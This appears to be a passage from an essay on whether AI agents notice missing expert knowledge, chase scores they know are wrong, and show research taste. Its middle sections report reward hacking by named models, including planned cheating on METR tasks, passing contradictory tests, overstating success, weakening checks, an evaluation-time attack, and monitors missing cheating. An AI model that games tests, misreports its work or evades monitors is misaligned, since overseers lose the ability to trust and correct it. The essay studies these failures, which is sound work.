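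An epistemic action can obtain missing evidence, rearrange existing evidence or create new evidence by trying something. The factory planner could ask the operator why she stopped a press, sort the breakdown records by who was on shift, or try a month without her on a press and compare it to a month with her. That trial could be expensive if she is as good as she seems.

This qualifies the optimists' argument. Calculating the value of information lets a planner rank the ways of learning that its software provides, but not add new ones. If the software only lets it search written records, the planner can't choose to listen to a press, however accurately it estimates the value of doing so. At best it could tell its owners that the records weren't enough.

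Experiments on other agents suggest that whether an agent asks for missing information depends heavily on the software that runs the model. *AM-Bench* (2026) measured how often agents asked for clarification when their instructions were incomplete. The rates varied about twice as much between the programs that ran the models (a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points) as between the models themselves (3.9 points).

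Liu and colleagues present an argument and propose an experiment, but report no experiments of their own. Researchers would tell some agents to take a particular epistemic action, and make the same action available to others without saying when to use it. The difference in results would measure how well agents recognise their own need for evidence, rather than just follow an instruction to get it.

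### Is any of this tacit knowledge?

Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a talk to software engineers, distinguishes implicit context, which someone could in principle infer from other information, from tacit context, which is undocumented and which people often haven't put into words even for themselves. By this standard, and by the strict sense of "tacit" used earlier, the main experiments compare as follows:

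| Study | What the agents lacked | Could someone have stated it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Facts about the day, and a few standing rules | Yes, usually in a sentence |
| Dong and colleagues | Evidence they had not yet found | It was already on record |
| Jiang and colleagues | Unwritten conventions in a codebase | Yes, and the agent later wrote them down |
| Wang and colleagues | Rules and practical know-how from a game | Yes, mostly as short advice |

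Jiang et al. and Wang et al. both use the word "tacit". Their cases are closer to tacit knowledge than a changed deadline is, because an experienced programmer or player may not think to mention something so familiar. But none of the four studies tests whether an agent notices a skill like the press operator's.

Shaw describes a real case that comes much closer. A chemical company had built a central control room to monitor its whole plant, but it gave less control than expected. Experienced operators had been anticipating trouble from a new smell or a changed sound as they walked around the plant, and they couldn't do this from the control room. When Shaw visited, the company was looking for a way to keep the advantages of both the control room and walking around.

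Missing facts can be harder to notice than a skill, though they are easier to obtain. Nothing in the records would reveal today's 10:00 deadline, but thirty years of stoppages and repairs may show that the operator is usually right. So an agent that fails Ask2Decide might still detect her skill if it analysed the records properly.

Researchers could test this directly by giving an agent a plant's history in which one worker's unexplained decisions predict failures that the sensors miss, then asking it to cut staffing costs. They could check that the worker's decisions contain extra information by using the method from the test on emergency doctors described earlier. They would then see whether the agent looked for that information before it recommended dismissing her.

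### Do stronger models notice more?

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five important details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. They chose tasks that models could almost never complete without asking for those details. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks when it had all the information and 39% when it had to decide what to ask. GPT-5.4 fell from 86% to 17%. None of the four models tested solved more than 10% of the programming tasks when it had to ask.

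The agent could detect many of the gaps only after it had started work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the missing details in the database tasks when it could explore the data, but 11% when it had only the written instructions. A planner that relies only on its instructions may therefore have little chance of noticing what they leave out.

Newer models do much better on *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 software projects based on real freelance jobs, each worth at least $4,000. The agent questions a simulated client and then builds the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, completed 67% of the projects and scored 87.5% on questions about what the client wanted. Claude Opus 5 completed 63% and scored 84%.

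But this test is easier on the agent, because the agent is told to clarify the requirements before it starts, and a second model checks that the client's replies are accurate and complete. GPT-6 Astra also helped the researchers identify the requirements behind the questions, which may have given it an advantage.

An agent that can judge when to ask won't necessarily do so. In *DelegationBench* (2026), which uses 156 invented scenarios, every model tested stopped to ask the user less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. Agents may also overlook the kind of knowledge long-serving staff have. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) found that coding agents were best at identifying a request's purpose and scope. They were worse at identifying the structure of the existing code, where one agent,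 Codex, covered only 42% of the expected points.

Stronger models probably notice more often. GPT-6.1 Sol had the fewest unworkable first plans in Ask2Decide, and the others in that comparison were "Flash" models, which are generally a company's faster and cheaper versions. It is harder to say how much the newest models have improved at noticing without being prompted, because neither Tang and colleagues nor Trinh and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, and the benchmark that did test them included an instruction to ask.

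### Teaching an agent to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained a fairly small model by reinforcement learning to ask better questions. Their score combines the share of missing details that the model finds with the share of its questions that are relevant:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of details the model finds, and precision is the share of its questions that are relevant. A model that finds four of five details by asking 50 questions, four of them relevant, has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%, so it scores only 14.5%. After training, the model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and database work.

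Optimists can reasonably take this as evidence that the weakness is shallow. The models could already do much of the work once they had the information, and training improved their ability to find what was missing. The Minecraft agent needed only a simple rule for when to ask and about a minute of an expert's time. A factory's owners could likewise tell their planner to ask the operator before overruling a stoppage.

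Pessimists can point out that in each case the researchers, rather than the agent, identified the need for help. Wang and colleagues knew that the agent would need help and decided when it should ask. Trinh and colleagues removed the details themselves, so they had a list of what was missing and could reward questions that matched it. A factory has no such list. Their score is also a proxy for good judgement about what to ask, and it counts any question that doesn't match the list as irrelevant. A model trained on it might learn to ask about missing thresholds and contradictory instructions, but not to ask the operator to show it around the presses.

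The transfer from one kind of task to another is some evidence against this worry. But the researchers created the gaps in the same way for both kinds, and a single stated answer could fill each one. A harder test would combine this training with the comparison Liu and colleagues propose, using gaps unlike any in the training. For example, the trained model might have to choose between relying on a plant's sensor data and spending part of its budget to observe an operator at work. If it observed her only when told to, the training would have taught it to fill in missing details but not to recognise a skill it lacked.

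## Do AI agents pursue a score they know to be wrong?

An AI agent may recognise an expert's value and still have no motive to act on it. Researchers can test for this by giving agents tasks in which the highest-scoring action is clearly not what the user wants. Most of these tests involve software, because people can score a program automatically and then read it to see whether it does the job.

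### Stronger agents and faulty rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), researchers trained agents on nine faulty rewards in four simulated environments, then scored them on the true reward. In one environment, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The true aim was short journeys, but the reward was average speed. Small networks let the cars merge, but larger ones learned to hold a car back because traffic on the main road then moved faster. The waiting car never reached its destination.

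More capable agents often earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one. In some cases the true reward dropped suddenly once the network reached a certain size. But these agents had no concept of a commute, so they can't have known they were doing the wrong thing.

### The over-optimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect of optimising a language model against a reward model, which predicts human preferences. Human labels are expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained proxy reward models on its preferences, optimised language models against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell.

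For reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold score follows the formula

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on things like the size of the proxy and how much data it learned from. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain is:

| Distance d | Gain in gold score |
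|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 1.78 |
| 8 | 1.35 |
| 12 | 0.07 |

Soon after 12, the optimised model is worse than the original. Early on, most of the answers the proxy rewards are actually better, but later, more and more of its top-ranked answers are ones it overrates.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model. GPT-4's judgements stood in for the gold score. Correcting for the length of answers, an obvious thing for a model to exploit, did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

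*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also accounts for the amount of preference data. In its model, the largest possible gain grows roughly as √(min{log M, K}), where M is the number of comparisons people have made and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, the preference data can't support further gains, and more optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The formula closely fitted the paper's experimental results, though the experiments again used a large reward model in place of people.

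Extra data helps slowly because the attainable gain depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Suppose the press operator compares 1,000 pairs of maintenance plans. By this formula, increasing that to a million comparisons would raise the attainable gain by only about 41%, and doubling the gain would take a trillion comparisons.

A model can produce any of these curves by drifting towards answers that its reward model overrates, without representing the error. To test motive, researchers need a model that can describe what its user wants.

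### What o3 said about its own plans

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, sometimes got very high scores by exploiting the scoring of a task instead of doing the work. When METR asked o3 whether one such plan it had produced fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, o3 consistently claimed that it had done what the user intended.

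METR also added instructions to one task and counted how often o3 planned to cheat in its first response. The results, as Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces them, were:

| Instruction added | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Please do not cheat | 80% |
| Please do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

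There were only 20 runs with each instruction, so the difference between 80% and 70% is two runs. The table can't show which wording works best, but none of them came close to stopping the behaviour.

This task was an extreme case. METR detected cheating by o3 in 0.7% of runs across its broad set of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times higher, or around 30%, on a set of AI research tasks. o3 could see the whole scoring function on those tasks, which may have made cheating easier and suggested the idea.

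People attempting METR's tasks were paid more for better scores, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. However, people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR occasionally saw them do.

The ten "no" answers are good evidence that o3 could tell the difference between the score and the user's wishes. That counts heavily against the idea that a model that understands its users will do what they want. The answers are weaker evidence about what o3 was thinking as it made the plan, because METR asked afterwards. OpenAI gave METR a sample of o3's private reasoning, and in the flagged cases METR found explicit reasoning about the cheat. So o3 planned the cheating, but a model can plan something without classing it as wrong. Rogero cites a 2026 benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included a stated rationale, often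 one that presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. METR also suggests that models may see some tasks as games in which unconventional solutions are allowed.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed much of this ambiguity in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered the tests for 349 real software repair tasks so that no program could both pass them and do what the written description asked. The agents could see the tests, but were instructed to follow the description and, if a test was wrong, to stop and explain why. Any agent that passed the tests had therefore violated its instructions.

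When the researchers added contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. In another version, where they changed a single expected result, GPT-5 passed 76%. It passed only 2.9% in the equivalent version of a set of short, self-contained problems. An agent's pass rate on one kind of work is evidently a poor guide to its pass rate on another.

Agents cheated more often on the impossible versions of tasks that were normally easy, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the cheating. Repeated failure did contribute a little, as letting agents submit several attempts, with feedback on the failed ones, raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

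In a factory, a conflict between a planner's instructions and its score could take months to show, whereas these agents could read the contradiction directly. Even so, in some cases it was unclear why an agent followed the test. Claude Opus 4.1 once gave a plausible engineering reason for doing so, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it was making an excuse or had misunderstood.

The behaviour also occurs in commercial products. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and some misaligned behaviour by those two and Google's Gemini CLI. Rogero cites the research organisation Transluce, which analysed real coding sessions and found agents overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work. Transluce classed nearly 2% of the sessions as severe.

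It isn't clear that more capable models cheat more often. ImpossibleBench found that they generally did, but newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Rogero describes a second comparison in which GPT models were the exception, and a third in which more capable models cheated less. He does think the cheating has become more sophisticated. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, apparently to do better on it.

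### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026 the problem became serious enough to spoil a measurement. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. Its time horizon depended on how METR scored those runs:

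| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The estimates can differ so much because they depend on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks of equal length, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three of six) if the cheating runs are excluded. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so these tasks are beyond the model's horizon by the first method, within it by the second and exactly at it by the third. Excluding cheating runs also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

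METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest is about the same as for Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest amounts to nearly seven working weeks. An owner who saw only the scores would have believed the highest figure. But the lowest may understate what the model can do, since it might have honestly solved some of the tasks where it cheated if it had tried. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of a model's ability when the model is willing to cheat, and the same would be true of a planner's excellent figures.

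METR evaluated the model under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

### Can instructions or training reduce it?

Some changes to instructions greatly reduce cheating. On ImpossibleBench's short problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when told to follow the description and pass all the tests. It still cheated more than 85% of the time when the instruction to pass the tests was left out, but only 1% of the time when told to stop and report any faulty test. This strict wording helped much less on longer repair tasks, where letting agents hand the task to a person greatly reduced cheating by OpenAI's models.

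*Reward Hacking*, an online digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates for that model and for Claude Opus 4.6 on impossible tasks, with and without an instruction not to cheat. Both models date from the first half of 2026 and Anthropic has released newer ones since. The table sets these results beside those of Zhong and colleagues:

| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
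|---|---|---|---|
| Strict wording, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict wording, short problems | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Strict wording, repair tasks | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict wording, repair tasks | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to hand over to a person | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to hand over to a person | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Told not to cheat, coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
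| Told not to cheat, coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Told not to cheat, computer use | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 31.6% |
| Told not to cheat, computer use | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Claude Mythos Preview cheated less than its predecessor without any special instruction, and responded better when given one. This suggests that changes in training helped, though the digest doesn't identify which. The option to hand over the task reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1 than in the OpenAI models.

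Developers can also limit agents' opportunities to cheat. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents then did worse on ordinary tasks. Letting agents read but not change the tests prevented some of the cheating without reducing their performance on ordinary tasks.

Punishing cheating in training is riskier. If developers use a second model to monitor for cheating and penalise only what it catches, training favours the cheating it misses. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86 to 89% of cases on the short problems but only 42 to 65% on the repair tasks. METR would prefer developers to use the monitor to find and fix flaws in the scoring. It also warns that a future model with far fewer visible faults might have learned to evade detection, which is why it was mildly reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly.

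A stranger remedy is "inoculation prompting", in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the score is acceptable. Rogero describes research by Anthropic in which learning to reward hack made a model much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model that the hacks were allowed worked better. One explanation is that a model with permission to hack is following instructions, so training doesn't teach it to break them. Researchers don't understand the effect well, and it has known gaps.

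### Is the score the goal?

These results can be read in two ways. The model's actual goal may be a high score, or the approval of whatever assigns it. Or training may have left the model with a habit of getting tests to pass, which it would reject if it thought about it. Christiano and Ngo disagreed about why training might produce either the goal or the habit.

O3's ten "no" answers don't settle whether it acted from habit or from a desire for approval. The model rejected its own plan, which seems to favour habit, but a model that wanted approval would also say "no", because most people would approve of that answer. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to change what the model expects to be rewarded and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

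Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested saved versions of o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. These taught one copy that the grader, the automated process that scores the model, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and taught the other copy the reverse. They put the claims in training documents because a model might recognise a claim in its instructions as a test. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

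A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time after learning that it rewards honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so training had widened the gap from 16 percentage points to 78.

The late version's behaviour depended heavily on its beliefs about the grader, whereas a blind habit of finishing tasks would have produced similar rates in both copies. Over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, while the balance between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferences by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points after researchers trained it to reward hack.

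This is the best evidence so far that a model can have something like the score as its goal. It applies to versions of o3 that the public never used, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. The experiment can't show whether the model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a model might care about having its individual actions reinforced, or about being deployed, instead of about reward itself. Models with these different motives would behave alike in most tests but could behave differently once nobody was grading.

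The results for released models are harder to explain by a single goal. If GPT-5 had cared only about passing tests, it would have had no reason to hand over the task, yet having that option cut its cheating rate from 54% to 9%. Cheating may have been a habit that a clear alternative could interrupt, or GPT-5 may have inferred that its evaluators would approve of handing over the task. O3 also responded strongly to this option, although polite requests not to cheat had barely affected it in METR's tests.

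Researchers could learn more by having a model judge its plan before it acts and then letting it revise the plan. They could use two copies of the model, as Højmark and colleagues did, only one of which had learned that graders reward the cheat. If both copies dropped the plan after judging it to be wrong, that would favour habit as the explanation for the cheating. If only the copy that hadn't learned this dropped the plan, pursuit of the score would be the better explanation.

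On present evidence, the late versions of o3 were pursuing the grader's approval to a considerable extent. Released models probably act from a mixture of that motive and bad habit, which varies with the task. If the factory's planner has a bad habit, its owners can do a lot for the operator by telling it to stop and ask whenever output conflicts with upkeep. But if it is pursuing the score, that instruction will protect her only while the planner expects someone to check.

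## Does AI-run research follow promising questions or good scores?

A research team often has no measure of its progress until its work is finished, and it has to choose what to try next using judgement that experienced researchers struggle to put into words. This makes research a hard practical test for AI agents. If they can acquire that judgement, they should be able to pursue promising questions without being given a score. If they rely on measurable objectives, they should do well only where there is a score to raise.

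### A feel for informative experiments

Researchers often call this judgement "taste". On one account, research taste is a learned sense of which experiments will be informative, so it means estimating the value of information by intuition. The planner that consulted a veteran about a new process could calculate the value of her advice because it had the possible answers and the payoffs. But a researcher choosing an experiment usually can't list all the possible results, let alone give each one a probability.

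Suppose a lab can run 20 experiments, and one in ten of the experiments that sound reasonable would produce a useful result. If the lab picks among these at random, it can expect two useful results. A researcher whose picks are useful one time in five could expect four, as many as the lab would expect from 40 random picks.

Research taste includes choosing a problem, which some researchers call strategic taste, and choosing how to approach it, which they call tactical taste. It also includes thinking of good experiments and recognising them, and a person or machine can be much better at one than the other.

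If taste is learned from experience, a machine should be able to learn at least some of it. In *Does AI speed up research?*, Iyer reports that Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, attributes taste to how much experience a person has had and how much they learn from each example. AI agents could have an advantage because many copies can share what they learn. They can also start from the traces of human taste in papers and lab notes.

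But the experience has to include feedback. A researcher may find out in an afternoon whether an experiment was informative, but only after ten years whether the problem was worth working on. Taste in choosing experiments should therefore be easier to learn than taste in choosing problems. Iyer doubts that developers can build good training environments for choosing questions, because a model can't replay the history of a science to see where other choices would have led. Taste is also largely specific to one field and goes out of date as the field changes.

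### Using citations to measure taste

An early benchmark tested whether language models could tell which research ideas would prove useful. The researchers ranked 38 papers from early 2024, all about using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning, by how fast they gathered citations over their first 15 months. One model reduced each abstract to its core idea, leaving out the results. Another then chose between pairs of ideas, and the researchers turned its choices into a ranking and compared it with the citation ranking.

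Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, all released in 2025, did about equally badly. It made no difference whether the researchers asked which project to pursue, which would gather citations fastest, or which had done so. Longer summaries of the methods, available for 25 of the papers, didn't help much. Gemini's ranking matched the citations better when it could read each paper's full introduction and methods. The correlation was then 0.525, but those sections often revealed something about the results.

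The researchers concluded that these models did not have superhuman taste, but would not say that the models were worse than people, partly because citation speed seemed to them a flawed measure. They had chosen it because it needs no expert judges and favours improvements that many other researchers can use quickly. But a measure that favours quick use will tend to undervalue work that takes years to prove useful.

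*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes an attempt to train taste directly from signals such as citations. One model, Scientific Judge, learns to pick the better of two papers, and a second, Scientific Thinker, learns to propose ideas that the first would pick. Its ideas received higher ratings for potential impact than those of the comparison models, which suggests that a model can learn something about what scientists value. But Scientific Thinker is optimising for predicted signals such as citations, which are only a proxy for scientific value, so further training could push it towards ideas that merely resemble highly cited papers.

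### Using experiments to measure taste

Three benchmarks from autumn 2026 do not use citations. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent ran the experiments for every model. By this measure, a model has twice a human expert's taste if it reaches the expert's score with half the computing time. The best models' taste has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval for the new doubling time of 1.7 to 5 months.

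*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests how well models choose between two ways to continue a long task. A model gets credit only if it chooses correctly with the options in both orders, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded 59.7% of the time.

In *rTaste* (2026), agents read a new paper, propose five cheap experiments, forecast their results and rank them. About three in five proposals from the larger models met the study's standard, compared with about one in five from two smaller models. Organising copies of a model as a research team did not measurably improve the proposals.

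These results suggest that tactical taste is improving, possibly very fast. They provide much less evidence about strategic taste, because people supplied the problem in *TasteVal* and the starting paper in *rTaste*.

### Two papers that their judges rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agent couldn't look up their findings. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 for its use of the model and a separate allowance for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission. They knew the questions well enough to spot a poor answer.

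One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data that a model for tables is working from.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but scored the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, the lack of an original contribution and the nearly unreadable writing.

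The agents tested good ideas badly and then dropped them. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent gave up on six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after trying them on artificial data. It spent the remaining days arguing that the kind of signal it had looked for did not exist, a conclusion one reviewer called "a huge leap".

Some invented figures show why the leap was too big. Suppose an idea has a 30% chance of being right, and a small test gives a positive result 30% of the time if the idea is right and 5% of the time if it is wrong. After a negative result, the idea still has a 24% chance of being right. The test has hardly changed the odds, so a researcher with five days left should run a better one. An agent that drops every idea after one negative result from such a test will discard 70% of its good ideas.

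The agents also had AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in the agents' own review process and raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They didn't start again, though they had the time and money to do so. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could use AI reviews to train better researchers. They can't yet tell whether the reviewers can recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

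Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents gave up more appealing claims when the evidence went against them. They gave too much weight to the most lenient of their outside reviewers, but on the whole they weren't optimising for a score. They failed because they abandoned promising questions too early and had no feedback on what to do instead.

Two papers can't support a general conclusion about AI research. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had no answer, which may have encouraged the negative findings. Some of the core team disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Better software might have helped, although GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same mistakes on the second question with different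 software. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its best candidate properly.

### Ten faults with clear scores

Results were very different when agents had a score to improve. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, to find training methods that reduce ten known faults in smaller language models, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed a method, trained the small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, sharing their results as they went.

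The score combined three to five benchmarks for each fault. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They then took the geometric mean, which multiplies the results together and takes the corresponding root. If a method closes 60% of the gap on each of two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is zero. As with the plant in which output and upkeep are both essential, an agent can't make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing well on the others. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

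The scores rose for all ten faults. The best method for each also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and it kept its advantage when the researchers applied it to a larger model. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. The researchers avoided this problem by choosing several different scores.

Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues, whose team includes Anthropic staff, don't treat this as a direct comparison. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea but never saw its score and couldn't revise it. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. A single trial run might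 have shown the participants what to fix.

The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it is luck, as with the best of the fifty shift schedules. The people's ideas did not go through that much selection. The unseen benchmark is a fairer guide.

The researchers started 30 runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well, so on problems like these, an experienced person's choice of starting point added nothing measurable. This doesn't show that human ideas are useless, since all the agents had read the same human research first.

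The two studies used the same AI model, so the contrast between them probably has more to do with the tasks:

| | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer an open research question | Reduce a specified fault in a small model |
| Feedback during the work | AI reviews of draft papers | Benchmark scores after every attempt |
| Time allowed | Six days | Up to 48 hours |
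| Final test | Review by the original authors | Unseen benchmark and simulated conversations |
| Result | Two rejections | Improvement on all ten faults |

An agent with a fast and reliable score needs much less taste. It can try 150 methods and keep the best, and dropping a good idea too early matters little when another attempt takes half an hour. It doesn't need varied ideas either. In the work on flattery, 98% of the agents' methods trained the small model on its own better answers, and agents that explored more widely did not score higher.

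The agents sometimes pursued a better score for its own sake. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had rerun an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. The researchers reported no methods from these attempts.

### Work that has no score

Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. Much of the judgement then goes into the benchmarks. Somebody had to decide that flattery was worth measuring and find several tests of it that were different enough to be hard to game. The agents could not have worked on a fault that nobody had noticed, because there would have been no benchmark for it.

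*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when research tasks are too vague to score reliably, agents could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice, even if no agent intends to deceive. Reviewers easily found the errors in the two rejected papers, but those reviewers had spent months on the same questions. A company that uses agents to answer questions nobody has studied won't have reviewers like that.

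Measures of progress in AI research can also miss what is hard to measure. Forecasters often extend trends in benchmark scores, or in the length of the tasks that models can complete, to predict when AI systems will do AI research themselves. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) calls the danger of relying on what is easy to measure "streetlighting", after the person who looks for lost keys under the street light because it is easiest to see there. One example it gives of work that current measures leave out is coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code, without a clear test of success.

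To show what the trends leave out, Epoch AI, a research organisation, listed over sixty tasks that make up research at a leading AI company. The tasks range from watching a training run for faults to deciding whether to scale up a training method. Epoch AI's staff rated how far AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human help). When a benchmark score rises, readers can use such a list to check which parts of a researcher's job the benchmark covers.

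The ratings are subjective, as Epoch AI says, and the list could become a misleading target. If AI systems automated 55 of 60 tasks, the share would be 92%, but research might still move at the pace of the people doing the other five. The list also describes how people do research now, and AI systems might skip some tasks, such as writing memos to colleagues, or make progress by a different route. Kirgis and colleagues accept that AI development may depend less on open-ended research than on improving well-defined scores. If so, agents without much taste could still speed it up a great deal.

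### Laboratory craft in text files

Agents also lack practical skill in sciences that rely on physical experiments. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, notes that language models know much of what is in papers and textbooks but lack the craft that scientists learn through years of practice and failure. Its examples are getting a cell line to grow and getting a simulation to run well.

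Scientists can supply some of this craft through agent "skills". These are instructions, often just text files, that tell an agent how to do a task and what to produce. A lab can write a skill once and share it, and can also give its agents access to old notebooks. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist, says she has turned parts of her research process into skills. She expects to start her day by reviewing what her agents did overnight and adjusting their direction.

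A skill can contain only what somebody manages to write down. It could tell an agent to warm a sample for ten minutes, or to distrust a certain instrument on humid days. Collins calls this relational knowledge, which is tacit only because no one has passed it on. A biologist who can see that a dish of cells "looks unhappy" would find that much harder to put in a text file. The essay also warns that agents could leave young scientists without the practice they need to develop judgement. If that happened, fewer people would eventually have any craft to write down.

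Agents can still contribute good ideas. Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher, used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He picked two candidates from his own expertise and reading, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of his showed any benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. This is one case with five drugs, and the company that built the system chose to publicise it, but it does show that an expert's taste is not always the better guide.

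Google DeepMind expects testing ideas to be the main bottleneck, because agents produce them far faster than laboratories can check them. That makes taste in choosing which ideas to test more valuable. If an agent proposes 1,000 treatments and a lab can test ten, nearly all the value depends on which ten it picks. The bottleneck also gives agents and funders a reason to favour questions whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics or programming, over questions that require waiting for cells to grow.

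### Is science moving towards questions with plenty of data?

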